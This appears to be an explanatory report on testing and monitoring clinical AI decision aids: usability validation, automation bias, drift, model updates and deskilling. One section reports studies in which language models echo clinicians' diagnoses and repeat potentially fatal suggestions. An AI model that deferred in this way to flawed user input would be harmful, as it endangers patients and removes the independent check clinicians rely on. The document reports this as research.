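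Cognitive task analysis examines thinking that an observer can't see. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, describe it as a way to draw out and record experts' unspoken knowledge of how they make decisions. They found 80 studies that had used it to examine how qualified clinicians decide in practice. An analyst might ask an experienced nurse who caught a case of sepsis early what she noticed first and what would have changed her mind. Perhaps a talkative patient had gone quiet, which the software could not have used if nobody had written it down. Such cues are worth collecting because a clinician can catch an aid's errors only if she has evidence that the aid lacks.

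Use-related risk analysis identifies the mistakes people could make at each step and the harm that could follow. The main US text on it is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. It recommends ranking these mistakes by the severity of the possible harm, because their probability is very hard to estimate in advance. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if the user does it wrongly or not at all.

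Analysts can search for errors in two directions. Failure mode effects analysis starts with the user's interactions with the device and works forward to the harm, while fault tree analysis starts with the harm and works back. Working back is essential for an AI decision aid, because an omission error may involve no interaction at all. An analyst who goes through the alert screen button by button will never come to the patient for whom no alert appeared, but will find that case by working back from a harm such as a patient with sepsis getting antibiotics six hours late.

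### A nurse, a doctor and a sepsis score

Suppose that a ward uses a score like the one in the Boston hospitals. Wards divide the work differently, but an analysis might look like this:

| Step | Information needed | If the score is wrong | If the score is late or silent | Checking work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse watches her patients between rounds | Appearance, behaviour, vital signs, time of the last score | A falsely low score gives her less reason to look again | A score that has stopped updating looks like a stable patient | Making sure the score is current |
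| Nurse responds to an alert | Fresh vital signs, changes since the last round, what raised the score | A false alert takes her away from other patients | She depends on her own rounds to notice the illness | Extra observations for each alert |
| Nurse decides whether to call the doctor | Her own findings, the ward's rule for calling | She calls about a well patient, or doesn't call about a sick one | She waits for an alert before calling | Explaining why she disagrees with the score |
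| Doctor looks for the cause | History, examination, blood tests, what the nurse saw | A high score leads her to stop before she finds, say, internal bleeding | An alert after she has ordered treatment adds nothing | Searching the record for what raised the score |
| Doctor treats or waits | Likely source of infection, allergies, risk of delay | The patient gets unneeded antibiotics, or needed ones late | Treatment starts late | Recording why she overrode the alert |

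Stays with no alert deserve the most attention. In the Boston counts, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of all stays and in 399 (about 1.5%) of the roughly 27,470 stays with no alert before onset. Without an alert, the chance of sepsis is therefore a little less than half the overall rate, which is useful to know but far from enough to rule sepsis out.

Silence can also mean that the software has stopped working. If the link to the laboratory fails, the screen may look the same as it does for a healthy patient. The screen could show the time of the last calculation and a warning when results are missing, so that the nurse can tell the difference. The FDA prefers design changes like these to warnings in a manual or extra training, because people forget their training and may not have the manual nearby.

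The work that the alerts create is easy to estimate. If each alert took five minutes of a nurse's time and ten of a doctor's, responding to alerts in the roughly 4,480 Boston stays that had one would have taken 1,120 hours of staff time. That is about an hour and three quarters for each patient with sepsis whom the software flagged. The estimate assumes only one alert per stay.

When the nurse phones the doctor and says that she is worried and that the score is 40, the doctor hears two reasons for concern, but the nurse may be worried only because of the score. The ward could reduce the risk of counting the score twice by having nurses report their bedside findings before the score.

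The FDA warns that analysis on paper is not enough, because the mistakes that users make often surprise the analysts.

### How interviews and usability tests changed an overdose alert

A badly designed screen can mislead clinicians even if the model behind it is sound. Militello, Diiulio and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*, based on their work on an alert at University of Florida Health. The alert uses a machine-learning model to identify patients at risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. It appears when a primary care doctor prescribes an opioid, and it suggests naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

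*Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool's design changed. The team interviewed five doctors, then ran two rounds of usability tests with four new doctors in each. The early design marked patients as "high risk" with a red pointer. Some doctors said they would respond by refusing the prescription or sending the patient straight to a specialist, but the designers had wanted them to review the treatment and follow the patient closely.

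The team changed "high risk" to "elevated risk", made the recommended actions more prominent and gave the risk as 1 in 125. At that rate, more than 99% of flagged patients would not overdose within three months. A doctor who took "high risk" to mean that an overdose was likely would have misjudged the patient's risk even if the model's estimate was accurate.

Other changes came from learning how the clinics worked. The team first planned to show the alert when someone entered the prescription, but support staff often enter prescriptions for the doctor to sign, so the doctor might never have seen it. The team moved the alert to the moment of signing. The second round of tests revealed another problem with only four people taking part. One doctor chose to order naloxone and then selected an option to discuss the risk with the patient, not expecting this to switch the naloxone order off.

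These sessions did not test automation bias. The doctors thought of a recent patient of their own and imagined the alert appearing, so there was no right answer to compare with their response. The team could not tell a doctor who accepted a false alarm from one who accepted a sound warning, and no session included a patient whom the model had missed. The doctors also only described what they would do. In the first round, none of them said they would dismiss the patient or stop the drug suddenly, which is encouraging, but the team did not compare the old and new wording in an experiment.

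The risk figure that doctors reacted to, 1 in 125, has also changed. The alert went live in 13 clinics in April 2025, and *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the risk among flagged patients as about 1 in 333. Doctors who took the earlier figure seriously might pay less attention to a risk less than half as large.

### Formative and summative tests

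The overdose sessions were formative tests, which designers use to improve a product while they can still change it cheaply. The FDA lets makers run them with rough prototypes, small samples and even their own employees. Participants can think aloud as they work.

A summative test checks the final design. The FDA calls it human factors validation testing and sets stricter conditions for it. Participants must represent the people who will use the device, and they must perform every critical task with the final version. The setting is usually simulated, but it should include whatever might affect performance on the ward, such as dim light, other alarms and interruptions. Participants must not think aloud, because they wouldn't do so in normal use. Their training should match what real users will get, with a gap before the test so that they forget some of it.

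Afterwards, the researchers interview participants about every error and every "close call", in which someone recovered from a mistake in time. They look for the part of the design that caused the problem. If the maker changes the design, it has to test the change.

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for this work. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, describes it as a general blueprint that European and UK regulators widely accept. Neither the standard nor the FDA's guidance strictly requires manufacturers to run a formative test, but according to Emergo, few devices pass validation without one.

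The FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance recommends testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and doctors do different things with a sepsis score, so they would count as two groups and the test would need at least 30 people. Manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law. Regulators elsewhere who follow the IEC standard do not set a number. The FDA still listed the 2016 guidance as final in April 2026 and has drafted another to complement it.

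The FDA pays little attention to workload in its guidance. It focuses mainly on whether people can use a device safely and effectively, and it advises against timing tasks in a validation test unless speed matters clinically. A decision aid could therefore pass the test even if it added half an hour of checking to every shift.

### What 15 people can show

The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99%.

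Those percentages depend on how common the problems are. If a share $p$ of users would make a certain error, and one user's performance doesn't affect another's, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants makes it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 15 participants, this gives:

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
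| 20% | 96% |
| 30% | more than 99% |

Most of the problems in Faulkner's software must have been common ones. The test would probably miss an error that one nurse in 100 makes, and a large hospital has many more than 100 nurses. Researchers would need about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing that error.

A test in which nobody makes the error is also weaker evidence than it looks. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with no errors among 15 people comes from solving

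$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.18$. A perfect result therefore cannot exclude an error that 18% of users would make.

The FDA accepts these limits because it treats validation as a qualitative exercise for finding and fixing design faults, and its guidance sets no maximum error rate. This works well for a fault like a confusing button, which one person's mistake can expose.

It works less well for automation bias. In almost any group, someone will follow wrong advice, so the maker learns very little from seeing it happen once. The maker needs to know how many more clinicians make errors with the aid than without it, and a test with 15 people is too small to give a useful estimate, as the wide confidence interval in the invented study of scans showed.

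### Why tests need seeded errors

A test of automation bias needs seeded errors, which are cases where the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. Suppose 15 nurses each receive a correct sepsis alert, and all 15 call the doctor. Eight may have examined the patient first, while the other seven relied on the alert alone. The test can't distinguish between the two groups, because following a correct alert gives everyone the right result. If the alert were wrong, the nurses who examined the patient would have a chance to notice.

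The FDA's definitions make it easy to leave out cases where a clinician follows incorrect output. The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result not caused solely by device failure. A nurse who follows a false alert can be said to have acted as the manufacturer expected, so the manufacturer could attribute the harm to the model's accuracy, which it tests separately. Nobody would then test whether the nurse could have caught the mistake.

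But the FDA's guidance allows makers to test whether clinicians notice the aid's errors. It recognises hazards that arise from use and device failure together, and it asks makers to consider rare situations if errors in them could cause serious harm. A maker could list "notice when the score does not fit the patient" as a critical task and define success before the test begins. Any maker that relies on clinicians to catch the aid's errors should do this, because otherwise it has not tested that safeguard.

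Participants may not expect errors in a test. In one of the FDA's sample analyses, a user doesn't check a component's expiry date because he didn't think the researchers would give him an expired one. The analysis classes this as an artefact of the test and calls for no redesign. A manufacturer could use the same explanation whenever participants miss a deliberately planted error, and the explanation would sometimes be correct.

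Researchers can weaken that excuse by telling participants how often the aid is wrong in normal use, as good training would, without revealing which outputs are wrong. A general warning need not spoil the test, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment were given one and still made many errors.

The best errors to seed in a test are ones the aid has made. A hospital that has run the aid in silent mode has a record of these errors and of what happened to the patients. Errors that researchers invent may be too absurd to fool anyone or more persuasive than anything the model would produce. The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, or it will reward clinicians who reject everything.

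Tests also need to account for false alarms. Another of the FDA's sample analyses describes a user who ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because the device has given so many false ones. A sepsis alert with six false alarms for every true one could lead nurses to ignore true alerts in the same way, but a test that shows each nurse a single alert will not reproduce this effect.

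### From the test to the ward

In the trials by Qazi and Jabbour, the aid gave wrong or misleading advice in half of the aided cases. An aid in routine use might be wrong in 5%. If clinicians working alone would be right in 75% of those cases, and 40% of them switch to the wrong answer, the added errors per 1,000 patients are

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.75 \times 0.40 = 15.$$

If half the advice were wrong, the same behaviour would add 150 errors. A trial's total error count is therefore a poor guide to the number of errors on a ward, and the switching rate is the better figure to carry over. Even 15 added errors may be acceptable, because the aid also corrects errors. If clinicians alone are also right in 75% of the 950 cases where the aid is correct, and adopt its answer in 60% of those they would have got wrong, the aid corrects about 140 errors.

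The switching rate may depend on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose a clinician is right 75% of the time and her errors are independent of the aid's. When they disagree, the aid is right 86% of the time if it is wrong in 5% of all cases, but only 25% of the time if it is wrong in half of them. A participant who notices that the aid is often wrong will sensibly trust her own judgment. On the ward, where the aid is wrong less often, she would have good reason to defer more, so the 40% switching rate from the trial could be too low. If 80% of clinicians switched, the 15 added errors would become 30.

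She may also check less, which would fit the earlier evidence that highly accurate automation misleads people more often.

Other differences have the opposite effect. On the ward, a clinician can re-examine the patient an hour later or ask a colleague, and over several months she may learn where the aid often fails. The aid's natural errors may also fall mostly on hard cases. If clinicians working alone would get only half of those cases right, they would have fewer correct answers to switch away from, and a 40% switching rate would add 10 errors per 1,000 patients.

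Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups the same seeded errors, one among mostly correct advice and the other among mostly wrong advice. The realistic version, with mostly correct advice, requires many more judgments. To get 100 judgments in which the aid is wrong and the clinician would have been right, researchers need about 270 judgments when half the advice is wrong and about 2,700 when 5% is wrong.

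If half of a sepsis score's outputs are wrong in a test, the test will have too few false alerts and too many missed cases to be realistic. About 85% of the alerts in Boston were false, so a test in which half are false will understate both the work of checking alerts and the temptation to ignore them. Only about 1.5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis. If half of the unflagged patients in a test have sepsis, nurses will quickly learn to check everyone, and the test will not detect complacency.

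### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Sivaraman and colleagues would object that even a realistic count of switches may measure the wrong thing. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, they call the usual measures (trust, reliance, acceptance and performance) a "trap", after their initials. These measures treat reliance as a yes-or-no choice and assume that the clinician and the AI do the same task.

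Sepsis software estimates the chance of sepsis, while the nurse and doctor are trying to work out what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it. Suppose a false alert sends the nurse to a patient who turns out to be bleeding internally. A study that scored only the sepsis decision might count rejecting the alert as a success and calling for help as an error, even though calling for help could save the patient's life.

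Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against applying results from one role to another, because clinicians could rely on the same model differently when it acts as an alert, a reference book or a colleague offering a second opinion. A broader test can also reveal problems that a better estimate of the switching rate would miss. When the team showed AI treatment recommendations to intensive care clinicians, the recommendations largely failed to match what the clinicians expected from such a tool, and the team went on to look for more useful roles for AI.

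This is a good argument for measuring what happens to the patient as well as whether the clinician agreed with the software, but a weaker one against seeded errors. A false alert can lead to a lucky discovery, but a missing alert prompts no action, so the objection hardly applies to omission errors. An occasional useful discovery also doesn't show that thousands of false alerts are worth the time they take. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measures of reliance but use them in more realistic work. Their article is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether the broader measures they favour would predict an aid's value any better.

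### First use with real patients

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small studies with real patients, sets out a minimum of 27 items to report. The IDEAL Collaboration, a network concerned with how researchers evaluate new treatments, says the guideline covers the aid's small-scale performance in real care, its safety before wider use, its human factors, and preparation for a large trial.

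The overdose alert has reached this stage. Hong and colleagues are comparing the 13 clinics before and after the alert went live, recording how doctors respond to it and interviewing some of the doctors. They considered assigning clinics at random, but the departments' leaders wanted every clinic to start together, so there is no control group.

An effect on patients may also be hard to detect in the pilot. Its main outcome counts a patient as doing well if any one of six favourable signs is present, including the absence of an overdose. Nearly every patient would have met that definition before the alert existed. Separate results for each sign, such as whether patients could get naloxone, would be far more informative.

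A hospital that ran its aid silently beforehand can also look for omission errors in live use by comparing how long patients with sepsis whom the score missed waited for antibiotics in each period. During the silent period, the lack of an alert could not have reassured staff. If these patients wait longer once the alerts are live, while other patients with sepsis do not, staff may be relying on the alerts to tell them whom to check. The hospital would have to rule out other changes, such as a new threshold or a busier winter, and look for sepsis among unflagged patients in the same way in both periods. At the Boston rate, 1,000 unflagged stays would include about 15 cases of sepsis.

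### Testing bias and workload in the same sessions

Before the sepsis score goes live, researchers could measure its effects on errors and workload in the same test. Each nurse would work two simulated night shifts, one with the score and one without, in random order and at least a week apart. Each shift would have 20 patients, two of them with sepsis. The researchers would prepare two sets of patients and use each set equally often with and without the score.

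In the shift with the score, the software would raise one true alert and six false ones, which is close to the Boston ratio, and would miss the other patient with sepsis. One missed case among 13 unflagged patients is a much higher rate than the one in 69 on the Boston wards, but a realistic rate would need a much longer shift. The false alerts and the missed case would all come from the software's own silent-mode records.

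The nurses would know how often the score is wrong in normal use. They could open a patient's record, take new observations, watch a short recording of the patient or call the doctor. They would see the score from the start, without first giving a judgment. In a parallel test for doctors, an actor would play the nurse on the phone.

| What the test measures | How |
|---|---|
| Omission errors | Failures to call the doctor about the patient with sepsis whom the score missed, minus failures for the same patient without the score |
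| Commission errors | Unneeded sepsis treatment that doctors give to falsely flagged patients, minus treatment of the same patients without the score |
| Verification burden | Extra minutes and extra items opened for the falsely flagged patients, compared with the same patients without the score |
| Mental workload | NASA-TLX ratings straight after each shift, reported scale by scale |

Because the same patients also appear without an alert, any extra reading is probably due to the alert.

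An initial test with 15 nurses and 15 doctors would be enough to expose the most obvious design faults, but estimating the bias would take more participants. If nurses missed the unflagged patient 25% of the time without the score and 45% of the time with it, researchers would need about 85 nurses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital should decide before the test how many extra missed patients and how much extra checking it would accept, or it will be tempted to approve whatever the test finds.

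Measuring automation bias and workload in the same shifts matters most when workload ratings fall. If nurses also miss more patients, some of the reduction may come from checks they no longer make.

Researchers would then interview each nurse who missed the unflagged patient and compare her account with the log. A nurse who never opened that patient's record needs a reason to look that doesn't depend on an alert, such as scheduled checks. If a nurse saw the rising heart rate but trusted the low score, more checks won't help, and the screen should show which facts the score is based on.

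## How models and their users change after deployment

Suppose the sepsis score passes its simulated night shifts and a ward starts using it. The test covered one version of the software, one mix of patients, and nurses who had worked with the score for a single shift. A year later, the ward may have different patients, and the maker may have released a new version. The nurses may have come to trust the score, or to ignore it. If the ward also uses a language model, the model's answers may vary with how a doctor phrases the question. Nurses also act on the alerts, which changes what happens to patients and therefore the records the hospital later uses to judge the score.

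### The same model with different patients

A locked model's parameters stay fixed until its maker releases a new version, but its accuracy can still fall when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was built on. Researchers call this difference dataset shift and the resulting loss of accuracy performance drift.

Even if its software doesn't change, a model's alerts can become less reliable when the disease it predicts becomes rarer. Challen and colleagues cite a study by Davis in which models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, produced more false positives as the condition became less common. In the Boston sepsis example, if sepsis became half as common and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its positive predictive value would fall from 14.5% to about 7.7%. Nurses would see about 12 false alerts for every true one instead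 of six.

Other shifts change what the model's inputs mean. Before 2020, fever and fast breathing were reasonable signs of sepsis in hospital patients, but patients with COVID-19 often had them too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes how a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care or wasted rapid response teams' time.

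Whether a hospital notices drift depends on what it measures. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged through a simulation of 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who was not, was 0.860 in the training data and averaged 0.875 in the simulation. The model had therefore not drifted by this common measure, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

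Both results can be right because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If 200 patients arrive in a day and the model overestimates each one's chance of admission by 4 percentage points, the ranking stays the same, but the model predicts eight beds too many. The 0.04 makes the model look better than it is, because the researchers had fitted it to those same patients. An error of seven beds would still matter to anyone planning staff for the next shift. Performance was worst between 2020 and 2022. Retraining the model every six months raised its average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining it every three months did no better.

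Clinicians are unlikely to notice gradual drift. A nurse who looks after 200 patients a year at the Boston hospitals would see six or seven with sepsis, and the model would miss two or three of them. If its sensitivity fell from 62% to 50%, it would miss three or four. Hospitals therefore have to look for drift across many patients, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that US and European regulators stress monitoring without specifying how to detect drift. Many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to check for it routinely. Tracking the model's inputs is quick but can miss changes that matter, while tracking its accuracy requires correct diagnoses, which may not be available.

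### When a better version makes the pair worse

Retraining can improve a model and still mislead the clinicians who had learned how the old version behaved. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it gets right everything that the old version got right. Suppose that an old version is right in 90 of 100 cases. The new version is right in 93, but it is wrong in 6 that the old one got right:

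| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps, here 84/90, or about 0.93.

Suppose a doctor has learned exactly where the old version fails. She follows it in the 90 cases where it is right and works out the other ten herself, getting half of them right, so together they are right in 95 cases. After the update, she still follows the software in the same 90 cases, but it is now wrong in six of them. She also still ignores it in the other ten, although it now gets nine of them right. Together they are now right in 84 + 5 = 89 cases, even though the software alone has improved from 90 to 93. A colleague who knew nothing about the software's weaknesses and always followed it would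 also go from 90 to 93, so the update harms only the doctor who had learned where the old version failed.

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how updating an AI affects the people who use it. Workers decided whether objects were defective with advice from an AI called Marvin, whose mistakes followed a simple rule, such as getting every small blue square wrong. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for declining the advice. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average. After 75 rounds, the researchers made Marvin 85% accurate. Workers did better if the updated version made no new mistakes. If it did, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the pattern of mistakes again.

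A clinical model's mistakes rarely follow such a simple rule, so doctors may learn less about them and have less to unlearn. But errors can still cluster in one group of patients. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a model that predicts hospital readmissions improves from 95% to 98% accuracy but begins to make errors on elderly patients, a group on which the doctor had learned to trust it.

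Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. The model that predicted deaths in hospital had a compatibility score of only 0.40, meaning that the retrained version got right only 40% of the cases the original had got right. That probably overstates the problem for a commercial product. If the old version is right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one in 93, the new one makes only 7 errors, so it must keep at least 83 of the old version's 90 right answers, a score of 0.92. A score of 0.40 is possible without a loss of accuracy only if the old model was right no more than about 63% of the time.

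Developers can reduce new errors by changing what the model minimises during training:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D.$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, $D$ is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of that extra penalty. In tests on three datasets, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* proposes fitting the penalty to each user, which could leave two doctors on the same ward with different models.

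Before switching to an updated model, a hospital can also run the old and new versions on the same patients and show clinicians the cases that only the new version gets wrong. Clinicians would need to see these cases even if a regulator had authorised the update in advance under a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a maker may make and how it will test them.

### Language models that echo the clinician

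A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can replace it or change its settings without anything looking different on the doctor's screen. The model's answers also depend on what the doctor types.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight language models in 21 configurations, some of which reasoned more than others before answering. Each configuration worked through 61 published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. Although the researchers told the models to do their own analysis, the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. With data from Everett's earlier trial with GPT-4o, the overlap in diagnoses rose more, from 8.3%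 to 79.4%.

When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when working alone, though some of that gain was copying. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often, so they usually kept a right answer. This drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while some versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

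This echoing weakens the model as an independent check. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the model instead copies the doctor's answer in half of all cases, that figure falls to 86%, not much better than the doctor alone. An independent model would contradict the doctor in 16 of every 20 cases she got wrong, but the copying model would do so in only 8.

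The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues gave them next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and experts graded the harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. If a hospital's provider switched models, its tool could therefore become much more or less likely to repeat dangerous suggestions, even if the hospital changed nothing.

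Changing a model's reasoning setting can matter as much. With no extra reasoning, GPT-5 replaced a wrong diagnosis after a sound argument in 86.4% of cases and kept a right one against a misleading argument in 54.3%. With more reasoning, the figures were 26.3% and 93.8%. After a switch to the second setting, a doctor used to the first might take an unchanged answer as strong evidence that she was wrong, even though the model now seldom changes any answer.

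The effect of wording also varied between models. When a clinician supported a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 was more likely to abandon the right one if the clinician gave reasons (45.7% against 16.5% without reasons), while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely to (42.9% against 73.9%). In three models, adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the diagnoses lost to a misleading list. Clinicians who are confident in a wrong diagnosis won't type this statement, but the software could add it.

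Lopez and colleagues scripted the clinicians' reasoning for the main tests, so the results don't show how often real doctors would mislead a model.

### Learning when to trust an aid

Clinicians also change as they gain experience with an aid. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn how well an AI's stated confidence predicts whether it is right. They recruited 200 non-clinicians online for 50 rounds of a task with moving dots. In each round, an AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence, and the participant judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the answer immediately.

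For one group, the AI was overconfident, and the best policy was to believe it only when its confidence was above about 75%. These participants improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Participants with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. For another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern well, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

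Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the equation

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The term $b$ is general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how much the person's estimate depends on the AI's confidence. At the start, $b$ averaged 0.60, which means that people thought the AI was right about 65% of the time when it claimed 50%. After each round, both terms shift in proportion to the gap between $v$ and what happened. When high confidence meant a wrong answer, people had to push $w$ below zero. Those who failed ended with $w$ near zero, so they had learned to ignore the confidence figure but not to reverse it.

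Clinicians will probably learn more slowly than the participants did, because on this account people learn from a case only if they find out the answer. The participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds. A radiologist whose aid is wrong in 5% of cases would need 500 cases to see as many, and she may never hear about the cancers that both she and the aid missed. If she mostly sees the aid being right, her trust will tend to grow. That could help explain why the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time, whether or not they should have.

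Learning how an aid behaves can also leave a clinician worse prepared for an update. If she has learned to discount the aid's overconfident figures and its maker then corrects them, she will trust the aid too little until she learns how reliable the new figures are.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Using an aid may also change how well a doctor works without one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

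The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

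Other things changed in the same months, so the doctors had not necessarily lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

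One result in the study fits Osmani's doubts about the cause. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the software, though the difference was not significant. Busier clinics or lower-risk patients would lower detection with or without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect software to spot polyps may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. The study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they inspect the lining, so it has little to say about this. van de Sande and colleagues recommend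 regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their published reply, the Polish researchers said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages below are not directly comparable between countries.

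| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The later Norwegian results come from after the researchers had removed the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software much, since it made no significant difference to them even while it was on. The less experienced ones did benefit, but they also gained ordinary practice over many months, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

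The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The study took place at a single centre, and the team included developers of the software.

Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish result alone suggests. They provide less evidence about what happens when the software is unexpectedly unavailable. A better trial would keep some endoscopists at each centre without AI throughout. If their detection rates fell too, the cause would be something other than the AI.

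### When the aid changes its own data

Once clinicians respond to an aid, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without it. If a hospital treated clinicians' final answers in the invented study of 100 scans as the truth, the aid would appear 86% accurate instead of 80%. If clinicians came to follow the aid every time, it would appear 100% accurate while still getting 20 scans wrong. Retraining the model on those answers would teach it to repeat the mistakes that clinicians had accepted.

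An effective alert can make a model look less accurate, because the cases it helps prevent are recorded as false alarms. If staff in Boston had seen the silent model's alerts and used early treatment to prevent 130 of the 650 sepsis cases it flagged, the records would contain only 520 correct alerts, and the positive predictive value would fall from 14.5% to 11.6%. Retraining the model on those records could lead it to classify patients like these 130 as low risk.

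A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who then get palliative care instead of treatment that might have cured them. Their deaths appear to confirm the prediction, and a model that keeps learning from new records will predict a poor outlook for similar patients more strongly.

An AI aid may influence even the comparison group in a randomised trial. In the Polish centres, detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than without it during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at working without it. This argument assumes that AI caused the fall in detection. If busier clinics lowered detection equally with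 and without the software, the comparison within those months would still be fair.

Experts can reread a random sample of scans without seeing the aid's output. But when a patient got antibiotics after an alert, nobody can find out whether she would otherwise have developed sepsis. To learn how often such patients would develop sepsis without an alert, the hospital would have to withhold alerts for some patients at random, which staff may refuse to do once they believe the alerts save lives.

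## Whether safety can be certified before deployment

It is hard to work out what an aid has done to patients once staff are acting on its advice, so a hospital would prefer to settle the question of safety before it switches the aid on. There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Patients' safety depends on what the clinician and the model do together.
2. Tests before deployment measure this for one version of the model, one group of users and one setting.
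3. The model, the users and the setting all change afterwards.
4. Nobody can bound the size of those changes in advance.

Therefore, a certificate issued before deployment cannot by itself assure safety.

### Does the argument hold?

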